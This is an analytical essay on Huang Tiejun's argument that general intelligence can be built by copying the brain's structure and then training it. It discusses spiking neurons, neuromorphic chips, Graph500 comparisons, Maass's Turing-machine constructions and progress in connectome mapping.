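# Huang Tiejun's case for building general intelligence by imitating the brain

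## Huang Tiejun, BAAI and the three routes to general intelligence

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Peking University and the chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. His goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks a human can. Since the 2010s he has argued that engineers can reach it by copying the physical structure of a brain. In his view, they should build the copy, train it, and then study how it produces intelligence. He rejects the common opinion that understanding should come first.

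Huang distinguishes three routes to AGI. One is to copy the brain. Another is to build large models, which are neural networks with very many parameters that learn from very large amounts of data. The language models behind chatbots are an example. The third is embodied learning, in which a machine acts in a physical or simulated environment and learns from the feedback.

Huang came to brain imitation from machine vision. He finished a doctorate in pattern recognition at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in 1998, then worked on video coding and image understanding. By 2017 his main interest was encoding information the way nerve cells do. *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) describes the resulting work at Peking University, where a team modelled the primate retina in detail in 2015 and 2016, then built a camera chip that emits pulses as a retina does. A primate retina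 averages at most a few tens of pulses a second, while the chip reaches 40,000, enough to read lettering on a fast-spinning blade. The team can also reconstruct the picture at any chosen instant from the record of pulses. The retina was a fairly favourable case for copying because the team had a working model of its code before it had the chip.

Huang describes BAAI as sitting between universities and companies. In a 2026 interview, available in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he says that professors can explore theory on their own but may need a year to find the money and team for a complete system, by which time the field may have moved on. Companies have the money but prefer methods that others have already shown to work. BAAI has fairly stable funding and standing teams, so it can commit both to an approach that is still what he calls a belief. *Huang Tiejun* (2025),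 from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, quotes a shorter version: "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do."

### The goal and its names

In 2017 Huang defined AGI as a machine that can handle the human range of tasks, adapt to its environment and even be aware of itself. Nobody has an agreed test for self-awareness, so it would be hard to tell whether a machine met this definition. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), object to definitions that include consciousness and other human traits, because such definitions may lead developers to aim for more than they need. They prefer "general AI", which keeps the word order of the Chinese term 通用人工智能 and doesn't refer to the human mind. Huang has since separated self-awareness from general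 ability, and in the 2026 interview he treats it as an open question.

Huang's case depends on the distinction between understanding intelligence (理解智能) and making intelligence (制造智能). In the 2019 review, the first is the scientific task of finding the mechanisms behind consciousness and its functions, and the second is the engineering task of building a self-aware machine that resembles the human brain. In 2017, Huang used the English name "imitationalism" for the method of copying the structure first and studying the result later. He calls the machine a brain-like machine (类脑机) in his Chinese papers and often a neurocomputer in his English ones.

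### Neurons, spikes and artificial networks

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other cells, the cell body combines them, and a long fibre called the axon carries the result onward as a spike, an electrical pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. The neuron fires a spike only when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. A synapse is the junction where the axon of one neuron meets a dendrite of the next. A spike arriving there raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage, depending on the synapse. According to Huang and colleagues, the human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons of several hundred types, with about 10¹⁴ connections among them. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections.

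Artificial neural networks keep very little of this. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as an all-or-nothing logical switch, and today's networks derive from their model. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on another number. Training changes these weights to improve the network's outputs.

In a spiking neural network the units exchange timed pulses, as biological neurons do, so the moment at which a pulse arrives carries information too. The simplest common model of such a unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, needs one equation:

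τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Here u is the membrane voltage, u_rest its resting value, I(t) the incoming current, R the membrane resistance and τ a time constant. The first term on the right lets the voltage leak back towards rest, while the second drives it up. When u reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and u drops to a reset value. Under a steady current, the voltage approaches u_rest + R·I. The neuron fires only if that level is above the threshold, and it then fires at regular intervals, which get shorter as the current increases.

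Real neurons are much more complex. The standard mathematical description, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, is a set of differential equations that takes many times more computation than an artificial unit. Even with the simple model above, the 2019 review estimates that simulating a whole human brain at its natural speed would take about 100 supercomputers the size of China's Sunway TaihuLight. This is why Huang is interested in neuromorphic devices, electronic components that physically imitate a neuron or a synapse, so that no processor has to calculate each one's behaviour.

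### Large models

Engineers on this route build a Transformer, a network design that computes how the tokens in a sequence relate to one another. Tokens are the units they split their data into, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Huang's example is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a long Chinese novel with clues scattered across dozens of chapters, where a reader has to connect passages that are far apart. The model is trained to predict the next token. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it assigns a probability to every candidate for xₜ, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Engineers call this autoregressive training.

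Nobody writes the rules of grammar or logic into such a model. Huang attributes its intelligence to the data shaping its structure, and compares this to evolution, in which an environment shapes organisms without a designer. His examples are OpenAI's GPT models, which began in 2018, and BAAI's Emu3, which extends the method to images and video by turning them into tokens as well.

Huang's opinion of this route has risen considerably. In 2019 he and his co-authors credited deep learning (the training of many-layered artificial networks) with breakthroughs in image and speech recognition, but thought its networks were too simplified compared with biological ones to support stronger intelligence. By 2026 he ranked autoregressive training first, as the only universal path for all kinds of data.

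### Embodied learning

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) defines embodied AI as artificial intelligence integrated with physical systems such as robots, drones and vehicles. It finds that many scientists and large companies in the United States and Europe regard language models and their multimodal variants as the most promising path to AGI, whereas China has a broader vision in which embodiment is a critical pathway. On this route, a system is supposed to become intelligent by learning from the results of its actions. For example, a robot that knocks over a cup by pushing it too hard uses that result to correct its next attempt.

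This route differs from the large-model one in its view of how meaning is learned. In a 2026 interview, Huang said that a symbol's meaning can be learned through direct sensory experience or through its relations to other symbols. A language model has no body, so it can learn only from the relations. Someone who thinks relations are not enough has a reason to build robots. Huang now thinks a model can learn a great deal from them, and he treats robot actions as one more kind of data to predict. BAAI converted Emu3 into a model that takes images and instructions as input and outputs actions, and tested it on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm must complete several manipulation tasks in a row. He reports that it did as well as models designed for robotics.

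That result only partly supports embodied learning. The route is supposed to add trial and feedback, but a model can learn to predict actions from recordings of successful movements without ever trying one and failing. Huang also doubts that a robot's experience covers enough of the world. He calls skills such as entering a room without hitting the table, or gripping a cup with the right force, "far from sufficient" because they leave out most of what physics and chemistry describe. He would add scientific measurements to the training data, down to how atoms and molecules interact. He therefore currently ranks embodiment below next-token prediction, as a source of data for it and an application of it.

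Earlier, in 2017, Huang had made a physical body part of his proposed neurocomputer. It would perceive through sensors and interact with others through the body, so that the artificial brain would have something to learn from. The 2019 review describes a precedent, the "Darwin" machines of the American biologist Gerald Edelman, which joined simulated nervous systems to devices that could act. The versions of 2005 to 2007 simulated about 50 brain areas with 100,000 neurons and 1.4 million synaptic connections, and imitated a rodent finding its way through a maze. A football-playing robot from the same programme won all five of its matches against a Carnegie Mellon University system that ran on classical AI. Edelman's machines combined brain imitation with embodied learning, as Huang's design would have.

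### Imitating the brain

Huang is best known for the route that aims to build a brain-like machine. He and his colleagues define this as an intelligent machine that follows the layout of a biological neural network, consists of neuromorphic devices, and specialises in information spread over space and time. Its intelligence is supposed to come from its structure, after training. They propose to imitate the brain's structure first, then obtain brain-like function, and only at the end understand the brain. In 2019 they called this the more feasible way to general intelligence, and described the biological network as its most direct blueprint. Huang stayed in the field when large models took off, and co-authored *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a review that appeared in August of that year.

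The review's examples are large spiking systems. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, links more than a million small processor cores, each able to simulate between 1,000 and 10,000 simple neurons in real time. A spike travels as a short packet that names the sending neuron but no destination. Routers look up the sender and send copies of the packet towards every connected neuron. This solves the problem of delivering each spike to thousands of cells, as happens in biology, which ordinary supercomputers do badly. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits on silicon wafers instead. In 2016 it had 4 million neurons and a billion synapses, and ran 10,000 times faster than biology.

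The authors count SpiNNaker as a brain-like machine, although it falls short of their own definition because its cores are conventional processors running software instead of neuromorphic devices.

### Brain emulation and "brain-inspired" AI

Chinese and English writers both use "brain-like" and "brain-inspired" loosely, for very different projects. The strict one is brain emulation, which reproduces a brain's neurons and connections closely enough that the copy behaves as the original does. Other projects take only a single idea from the brain. Convolutional networks, the standard tool of image recognition for years, took their layered design from findings about the visual cortex, but they don't copy the cortex itself. Yang, Shen and colleagues, in *Recent advances and future prospects in brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, use "brain-inspired" in this wide sense, for systems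 that draw on the brain's structure and function to save power and generalise better.

In their 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues sort uses of the term "brain-inspired" by how closely the AI is modelled on the brain. In the strictest use, researchers run accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes on a computer to reproduce the behaviour. In a looser use, ordinary algorithms simulate cognition, and their makers point out a resemblance to the brain afterwards. In the loosest, any AI counts as brain-inspired because intelligence first arose in brains. Huang's proposal fits the strictest use. It matches the second of the study's five theoretical paths to general AI, reverse-engineering a human brain "on the assumption that what emerges is intelligence."

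His vocabulary is less strict than his proposal. The 2019 review says that "brain-like" refers mainly to structure, but it describes the relation to the brain with verbs that range from simulating it to merely drawing on it. Two 2009 projects described in the review show how much these approaches can differ. An IBM group simulated a network on the scale of a cat's brain, with 8.61 trillion synapses, using the simple integrate-and-fire neuron. The neuroscientist Henry Markram's team in Lausanne modelled a single column of a young rat's cortex, with only 10,000 neurons and tens of millions of connections, but in fine anatomical detail. The rat model produced gamma oscillations, a rhythm that the review associates with biological networks. This is slight evidence that reproducing a brain's structure faithfully can also reproduce a function, although a rhythm is a long way from general intelligence.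 IBM's simulation was far larger, but size alone does not make an emulation, because a network can have as many synapses as a cat's brain without being wired like one.

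## The argument for building before understanding

In January 2015 Huang wrote an article for the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* that asked whether humans can create a "super brain". Another on brain-like machines followed in *Guangming Daily* that December. He gave the academic version of his case in 2017, and again with two co-authors in the 2019 review. It has four premises:

1. Explaining how the brain produces intelligence is harder than copying its structure, so nobody should make the explanation a condition of the copy.
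2. Engineers have often made a working thing before anyone had the theory of it.
3. The brain's functions come from its structure, so a machine with the same structure and similar components will have similar functions.
4. The structure is complex but finite, with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and a copy that is accurate down to the neuron and the synapse is accurate enough.

Huang concludes that engineers should imitate the brain's structure, train the result and explain it last. His claims about difficulty and the history of engineering only remove an objection to this plan. His argument depends on his claims about structure, since they are the reason to expect the copy to work.

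### Imitationalism and the older schools of AI

In *Research on multimedia technology 2015*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2016) contrast "imitationism", as they spelled it then, with four older approaches. Symbolism writes knowledge down as symbols and rules. Connectionism trains networks of simple units, behaviourism builds machines that respond to their surroundings, and statistical methods fit probabilities to data. Imitationism takes its design from the brain. The aim is to imitate the brain in structure, approximate it in devices and surpass it in intelligence, mainly through learning and training rather than hand-written programs.

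Of the four, connectionism comes closest to the reasoning of Huang and colleagues. In their 2019 summary, connectionists argue that a neural network produces human intelligence, so people should construct a network to get intelligence from it. The two approaches differ on how closely the network must match the brain, because a connectionist may invent any layout that trains well.

In 2017 Huang objected that most AI approaches presuppose an understanding of intelligence. That is too broad, because the objection fits symbolism, where a programmer has to know the rules before writing them, but hardly fits connectionism. Two years later he and his co-authors cited deep learning in support of their own position. They argued that its networks have a clear structure and work well, though nobody can say quite why, and that the theory is a task for later. This example supports building before understanding,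 but it gives much less support to copying the brain, as the success of large models has since made clearer.

### Is explaining harder than copying?

Huang and colleagues argue that requiring understanding before building puts the cart before the horse, because it makes solving one problem depend on solving a harder one.

The state of neuroscience gives this argument some support. In *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* ("Three directions for brain research"), the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming (2019) writes that researchers understand well how a nerve cell encodes and transmits information, but know very little about the network as a whole and have only a shallow grasp of emotion, thought and consciousness. Huang's method is meant for this situation, in which people know the parts but can't explain the whole. Yet the president of Zhejiang University, in an article on the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu), lists the same gap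 among the obstacles to an artificial "super brain".

The two men agree on the facts but disagree about whether the parts and their connections are enough. Huang can't settle this by arguing that building a brain is easier than explaining it, because he would first have to show that building doesn't require the explanation. If it did, the builder would have to do both, and building would be at least as hard as explaining.

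Huang could reply that evolution produced brains without any explanation of how they work, which shows that an explanation isn't strictly necessary. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of trials, which no engineering team will have.

Several Chinese researchers, unlike Huang, put understanding before building. Yu Shan (2016), in *从脑网络到人工智能* ("From brain networks to artificial intelligence"), describes brain-like computing as understanding in depth how the brain processes information, then building on that understanding. *From Brain Science to Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls for a connection "from knowing the brain to simulating the brain." In an interview in Ji Wenchao (2026), *中国科学院院士张旭*, Zhang Xu, the head of the Chinese Neuroscience Society, likewise speaks of borrowing the brain's working principles.

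I would not be safe to read all of this as disagreement with Huang, because Yu and Zhang want something smaller than a brain.

Yu wants computers that use less energy and handle language and complicated scenes better. Zhang contrasts the brain's 20 watts with 8 megawatts for an artificial system of the same size. An engineer who wants to save power can borrow a single principle from the brain, but must understand it first.

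Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, disagrees with Huang more deeply. In a July 2026 speech reported in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯* (Song Yajuan, 2026), he said that asking what general intelligence is amounts to asking what a human being is. He requires a general agent to set its own goals, driven by an internal system of values. Designing those values requires a theory of them.

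Huang could answer that a copied brain would have the original's motives without anybody designing them. But Huang and colleagues describe the structure to be copied as mainly the network of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Hunger, fear and much of reward signalling depend on regions beneath the cortex, so a copy of the cortex alone might have few motives.

### Glue, flutes and the aeroplane

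Huang's examples of things people built before they understood the theory are glue, the flute and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The first two are historically accurate. People were gluing stone points to handles and boring finger holes in bone tens of thousands of years before anyone could explain adhesion or how a column of air vibrates.

However, people making glue and flutes could experiment cheaply. A flute maker who bores a hole in the wrong place hears the mistake at once and can try again with another bone. If an artificial brain does nothing intelligent, its builders are left with one very expensive failure, and the fault could lie in any of 10¹⁴ connections. Glue and flutes also aren't detailed copies of anything in nature, so they are no precedent for reproducing a function by copying a structure.

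The aeroplane matters more, because in 2017 Huang counted it among the successes of imitation itself. By 1903 the Wrights knew a good deal about flight. They calculated lift with an equation they had taken over from earlier experimenters:

L = k · S · V² · C_L

Here L is the lift, S the wing area, V the speed through the air, and C_L a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant k converts speed into air pressure. In pounds, square feet and miles per hour, its accepted value was 0.005, about 50% too high. The brothers' 1901 glider lifted far less than they had calculated. They calculated a value of about 0.0033 from their own flights, then built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small model wings. The glider they designed from these measurements in 1902 performed much as they expected.

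The Wrights lacked the explanation of why air flowing round a wing pushes it upwards, which Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were working out in the same decade. So Huang is right that they built the machine without waiting for the theory. But they had measured how changes to the wing affected lift, the function they wanted, and nobody has a table of such measurements for intelligence.

The equations for neurons and synapses describe how the brain's parts behave. Huang could reply that they are neuroscience's own wind-tunnel data, but they are more like tests of the strength of the Wrights' spruce and cloth than measurements of a wing's lift.

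An aeroplane does not copy a bird's structure either. In a talk abstract (Auburn University, 2019), Kenneth Ford compares AI with artificial flight and recalls that people who attempted flight long imitated the behaviour and details of birds. A bird's flapping wing provides both lift and thrust. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley separated the two, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust, and the Wrights followed him. They still learned from birds. Wilbur Wright watched how buzzards kept their balance by twisting their wingtips, then found a mechanical way to twist a wing. This is much closer to borrowing principles, as Yu and Zhang recommend, than to imitationalism.

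### From the same structure to the same function

Huang and colleagues expect a simulation of the brain to produce brain-like functions once it is accurate to within a certain range. A wider range makes this a stronger claim. Anyone who believes that the mind has a physical basis will accept that a perfect duplicate of a brain would do what the original does, but Huang's argument requires this to hold for an approximate duplicate made of different materials.

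Approximate copies often work. A locksmith can copy a key in a different metal without having seen the lock. But the locksmith knows that the shape of the blade matters and the colour doesn't.

Brains tolerate a good deal of variation. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives part of the crustacean stomach. Very different combinations of synaptic strengths and membrane properties produced almost the same rhythm. A copy of a brain may therefore not need to reproduce the exact value of every connection, which helps Huang's case.

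An error that affects every cell in the same way, however, could make a simulation fail completely even if its wiring is perfect. A general anaesthetic, for example, leaves the brain's wiring in place but makes the patient unconscious by changing how the cells respond. Simulating small animals from their connectomes is the obvious way to find out how much error is tolerable.

The premise also asks for similar components, and Huang and colleagues wonder whether the right ones could do more than save power. They raise the possibility that a brain-like machine might surpass the Turing machine, the idealised computer with which Alan Turing marked the limits of computation in 1936. They draw on a proof by Wolfgang Maass that a finite spiking network can do whatever a Turing machine can. His network stores a string of binary digits b₁, b₂, … b_l in the time lag between two rhythmically firing units:

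φ = Σ bᵢ · 2^(−i−c)

The constant c keeps the lag φ shorter than one cycle. Since a lag can in theory take any value, one lag can hold a string of any length, and a single operation can change the whole string.

But each further digit halves the difference that has to be detected. With a cycle of 10 milliseconds and c set to zero, the twentieth digit changes the lag by about 10 nanoseconds, whereas a spike lasts a millisecond or more. The noise in real neurons would wipe out a difference that small. Huang and his co-authors leave the question open, but this construction, at least, gives little reason to think that a physical network would get past Turing's limit, or that a good digital simulation would miss something essential.

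### Which details to copy

The brain is finite, and a data centre could store a list of its connections. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so recording the receiving neuron for each of 10¹⁴ connections would take about 460 terabytes. Huang and colleagues see no insurmountable technical barrier to determining the properties of neurons and synapses by experiment.

Others had made similar forecasts. In 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering named reverse-engineering the brain one of its grand challenges, and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski called the goal "increasingly plausible". Scientific American's sceptical reply, *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, mocks the idea that more knowledge and faster computers will lead to a machine that mimics the brain.

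The 460 terabytes don't include the strength of any synapse or its position on the dendrite. Position matters because dendrites are electrically excitable, as the Chinese neuroscientist Zhang Xiangtong found in 1952, and so do more than carry signals passively to the cell body. The data also leave out chemicals such as dopamine, which alter how whole populations of neurons respond and learn, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which clear away chemical transmitters and influence how synapses work.

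Huang's 2017 design allows for some of this by including neurons, synapses and other "essential" neural components. This is his reply to the charge that he copies too little. But somebody has to decide which components are essential. According to a passage that ArtsJournal quotes, to spot the things that make the brain work, "we need to understand how it works", or at least have a theory that a simulation can test.

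Noise is a good example from Huang's own review. Ion channels open and synapses release transmitter partly at random. Huang and colleagues report theoretical work in which this randomness lets a spiking network sample from a probability distribution, and so reason about uncertain things. An engineer would normally treat the randomness as a defect and remove it. If brains do use noise this way, a copy without it would lose an ability, and it took a theory of function to see why.

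On synaptic strengths Huang has a better answer, which is training. A newly built machine needn't contain an adult's memories if it can learn its own. The review traces the idea to Turing, who proposed in 1950 to build a machine like a child's brain and then educate it. For this the copy needs the brain's rules of learning, and neuroscientists know some of them. Bi Guoqiang and Poo Mu-ming found in 1998 that a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. The usual mathematical form is:

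Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt > 0
Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt < 0

Δw is the change in strength, and Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the time between spikes increases.

A rule for changing the strengths of connections still doesn't change which neurons are connected. Poo, quoted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017), points out that the structure of the brain's network changes significantly over decades. A map records one moment of that process. In SpiNNaker, the Manchester machine, software fills in the routing tables before the network starts to run, so training acts on connections the builders chose. Huang could add rules for growth to the design, but that would require finding out what those rules are.

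In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom agree with Huang on the main point. They say an emulation needs a complete record of the brain's low-level structure and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an explanation of how the parts together produce intelligence. People might obtain the whole record and still lack that explanation.

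They are more careful than Huang about how much detail an imitation needs. They list eleven levels, from models of whole brain functions down to quantum effects, and treat the choice among them as an open empirical question. Participants at their workshop tended to expect the answer to lie between spiking networks and models that include the cell's chemistry. By their estimates, running a human brain in real time takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second at the level of spiking neurons, 10²² with detailed electrophysiology and 10²⁵ with metabolism as well. If Huang is wrong that modelling neurons and synapses is enough, the job could require ten million times as much computation.

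Huang can fairly reply that his goal is easier. Sandberg and Bostrom ultimately want to reproduce a particular person's mind, with its memories, while Huang wants general intelligence and would accept a brain that resembles no particular person's. He therefore has less need for exact synaptic strengths. But that is no reason to think he can leave out dendrites, dopamine or glia, since every human brain has them.

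### Would a built brain explain the natural one?

Huang and colleagues expect that once people have built an intelligent machine, studying how it works will help them explain the human brain sooner. A machine is easier to study than a brain because its owners can record every unit, stop it, change something and run it again.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this on a simpler object in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They took the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, and analysed it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run three video games, including *Donkey Kong*. In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time. Nearly half of these lesions stopped all three games, nearly half had no effect, and the rest stopped only one or two.

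A transistor whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* performs some tiny step that the game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that it is responsible for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also found many patterns in the transistors' activity, but the patterns didn't reveal how the processor is organised or how it handles information. Their methods didn't explain how the processor works, even though they had a faithful working copy and every measurement they could want.

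Huang could object that engineers do understand the 6502, but this is largely because people designed it and documented the design. A copied brain would come with no such documents.

Huang could make a stronger reply. With a working copy of the brain, researchers could remove a whole class of detail, for example by giving every neuron a simpler dendrite, then retrain the machine and see which abilities remained. This would show them which details intelligence needs, which is hard to learn from a living brain. But to build the first machine, they would already have had to guess which details those were.

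## The plan to map, build and train an artificial brain

Huang published his engineering plan in 2017, in *Imitating the Brain with Neurocomputer*. Its three steps are reverse engineering, physical imitation and fostering.

Neuroscientists produce the blueprint by reverse engineering the brain. They measure how each type of neuron and synapse responds to signals, and map which neurons connect to which. To trace single synapses, they usually cut a preserved brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice with an electron microscope and follow each fibre from one picture to the next. The brain is dead by then, so the measurements of how cells respond have to come from earlier recordings or from other animals.

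In the second step, engineers build those neurons and synapses as neuromorphic devices and wire them according to the map. The result is something like a newborn's brain. Trainers then feed it data, or connect it to sensors or a robot body, until it can do what a brain does. Huang calls this training "fostering."

Beijing adopted a version of this plan as public policy in September 2015, when the city's science and technology commission announced a programme that Huang and colleagues describe. By 2019 its main products were Huang's retina chip and Tsinghua University's Tianjic, a chip that runs both spiking and ordinary artificial networks. The second Tianjic has about 40,000 neurons and ten million synapses, but it does not reproduce any brain's wiring, because its designers started building without waiting for the mapping step.

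### Why Huang wants new hardware

Huang and colleagues accept running the copied brain as software on a supercomputer, without the new devices, only as a stopgap. This is partly because computers since John von Neumann's design of 1945 have stored data apart from the circuits that calculate with it. To simulate one synapse, a processor has to fetch the synapse's strength from memory, use it and often write a new value back. A biological synapse stores its strength where it acts on the signal, and 10¹⁴ of them can work at once.

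IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip suggests how much power brain-like hardware could save. It has 4,096 small cores, each with its own memory and 256 neurons, for a total of about a million neurons. It used 65 milliwatts with its neurons firing 20 times a second on average. Huang and colleagues put this at about a five-thousandth of what a conventional processor with as many transistors consumes. However, two chips with the same number of transistors may do very different amounts of useful work.

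Zhang Xu repeated the argument about memory in September 2026, in the interview that Ji published. He said stacking chips in layers and packaging them more tightly reduces energy use only slightly, because memory and processing remain separate.

Huang now also argues that machines compute far more than they need to. In a June 2026 interview, 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he says that when an eye catches a single photon in the dark, it should trigger one neuron and then a chain of reactions, whereas robots wastefully process 30 one-megapixel images every second. This is a good reason to build sensors like his retina chip, but an engineer can attach such a sensor to an ordinary artificial network without copying a brain.

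His complaint that artificial neurons are too simple has held up less well. According to a 2024 review by Wang and colleagues, including Huang, networks that leave out the biological detail suit the way computers process signals and are easier to stack. Engineers could therefore build very large networks, which performed strongly. The missing detail may still matter for some abilities, but most of what AI has achieved since 2019 did not require it.

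The 2019 estimate was that simulating a brain with simple neurons would take 100 TaihuLights. Each managed 9.3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on the standard speed test and drew about 15 megawatts. Together they would draw 1.5 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies, to do what a brain does on 20 watts. Supercomputers have since become more efficient. El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the ranking in late 2025, reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on about 30 megawatts, so five of them would roughly match the hundred TaihuLights for a tenth of the power. Those five would still use more than seven million times as much power as a brain.

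### Counting spikes as graph traffic

Huang and colleagues consider communication a more serious problem than arithmetic. They measure it in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of the Graph500 ranking of supercomputers. The Graph500 test gives a computer an enormous random network and times how quickly it can follow the links. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as one link followed, the brain's score is the number of connections multiplied by the average firing rate. With 10¹⁴ connections and an assumed rate of one spike per second:

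10¹⁴ connections × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁴ TEPS

Huang has claimed that the brain is about 30 times as fast as the fastest computer, though the 2019 review gives the lead only as "an order of magnitude". The 30-fold figure matches a 2015 estimate from the research group AI Impacts, which put the brain between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS and IBM's Sequoia, then among the fastest machines, at 2.3 × 10¹³. The 30-fold lead comes from the top of that range. In the example above, the brain is only about four times as fast as Sequoia, and its neurons would have to fire an average of seven times a second for it to be 30 times as fast. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003, from the energy available to the human cortex, that neurons there fire well under once a second on average.

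In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 Nvidia processors topped the Graph500 with 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, four times the brain's score in the example. The brain would stay ahead only if its neurons averaged more than 4.1 spikes a second, so Huang's claim is probably out of date on this measure. His point about energy still holds, since those processors can draw 5.7 megawatts together. The test is also easier than a brain's work, because following a link in a graph takes one step, while a spike has to change the receiving cell's voltage at the right moment and may also alter the synapse.

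### Could it do more than a Turing machine?

Huang and colleagues ask whether a brain-like machine could surpass the Turing machine. They mean future machines with physical neurons, which would vary continuously and be truly random. They exclude SpiNNaker because its neurons are ordinary software.

To prove that a spiking network can match a Turing machine, Maass first designs small groups of neurons that can delay a spike, compare two time lags or multiply a lag by a fixed number. From these he builds a stack, a store that gives access only to the digit added last. To add a digit b, the network halves the lag φ that holds the string and puts b in first place:

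φ_new = φ/2 + b · 2^(−1−c)

To remove the digit, the network checks whether the lag is at least 2^(−1−c). If it is, the digit was 1, and the network subtracts that amount. It then doubles what is left. A Turing machine reads and writes on an endless tape. Two stacks can replace the tape if one holds everything to the left of the reading head and the other holds everything to the right.

Huang and colleagues report two reasons Maass gives for thinking spiking networks superior. The first is that they can change a whole string of digits at once, which makes a network faster but doesn't necessarily let it compute anything new. The second is that they can accept any real number as input. This could take them past Turing's limit, because a real number's endless digits might encode answers that no program can work out. But somebody would have to supply that number, and the network would have to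 read it with unlimited precision. In 1998 Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that common kinds of noise reduce analogue networks to the power of a machine with a fixed, finite memory, which is less powerful than a Turing machine.

True randomness doesn't help by itself either. A group that included Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a machine with access to fair coin tosses can reliably compute only the functions that an ordinary machine can.

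The review also argues that the human mind already exceeds the Turing machine. Its example is that people invented the concept of a limit and so know that the endless binary fraction 0.111… equals 1, while a Turing machine treats the two as different numbers. The argument is weak because a proof program on an ordinary computer can derive the equality from the definition of a limit, as a student would.

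### Forecasts and results

Most of Huang's dates concern the brain-like route. Those for large models and robots come from the 2026 interviews in Geopolitechs and 智东西.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole brain-like plan will take "dozens of years" | 2017 | Too early to judge |
| Breakthroughs in brain mapping within a decade | 2017 | Correct for the fly and for small pieces of mammal cortex |
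| A detailed map of the human brain in about 20 years | 2019 | Due around 2039; the pieces mapped so far are about a cubic millimetre |
| A machine close to the brain in structure and far beyond it in performance, in about 20 years | 2019 | Due around 2039; no machine has the wiring of a whole mammal brain |
| A BrainScaleS system of 500 to 5,000 wafers by 2022 | 2019 | Wrong; the system stayed at 20 wafers |
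| Robots as good as people at everyday work in two to three years | 2026 | Due in 2028 or 2029 |
| General intelligence through large models | 2026 | Already here "to a certain extent", in Huang's view |

The BrainScaleS forecast also contained an arithmetical mistake. At 200,000 neurons a wafer, 500 wafers would hold 100 million neurons, not the 500 million given in the 2019 review. The review adds that such a system could simulate a human brain in real time, because its circuits run 10,000 times faster than biology. The corrected figure would still be enough in theory, since 100 million neurons at that speed could simulate 10¹² biological ones. However, each analogue neuron is a physical circuit, and would have to save its state and reload its connections each time it switched between the thousand biological neurons it represented. The speed therefore helps researchers simulate a small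 network over a long period rather than a larger network.

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which funded BrainScaleS, ended in 2023. By then, the Heidelberg team had turned to a second generation of the system, with 512 neurons on each chip.

Other neuromorphic machines have grown larger. In August 2025, Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, which has over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and runs on about 2,000 watts. It has about 2% of the neurons and 0.1% of the connections that Huang's plan requires, and its wiring isn't based on a map of a brain.

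### How far the maps have come

In 2019 Huang and colleagues were encouraged that a team had imaged a whole fly brain in three days, but the neurons and their connections must still be traced from such images. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first connectome of an adult fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, using electron-microscope images that another team had released in 2018. Software traced the fibres, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take some 24 million person-years, so Huang's date of 2039 depends on software doing nearly all of this work.

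The MICrONS programme, which an American intelligence research agency started in 2016, published its map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in April 2025. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the living mouse watched films. The map is especially useful for Huang's purpose because researchers can check a simulation of the wiring against the activity recorded in the same tissue.

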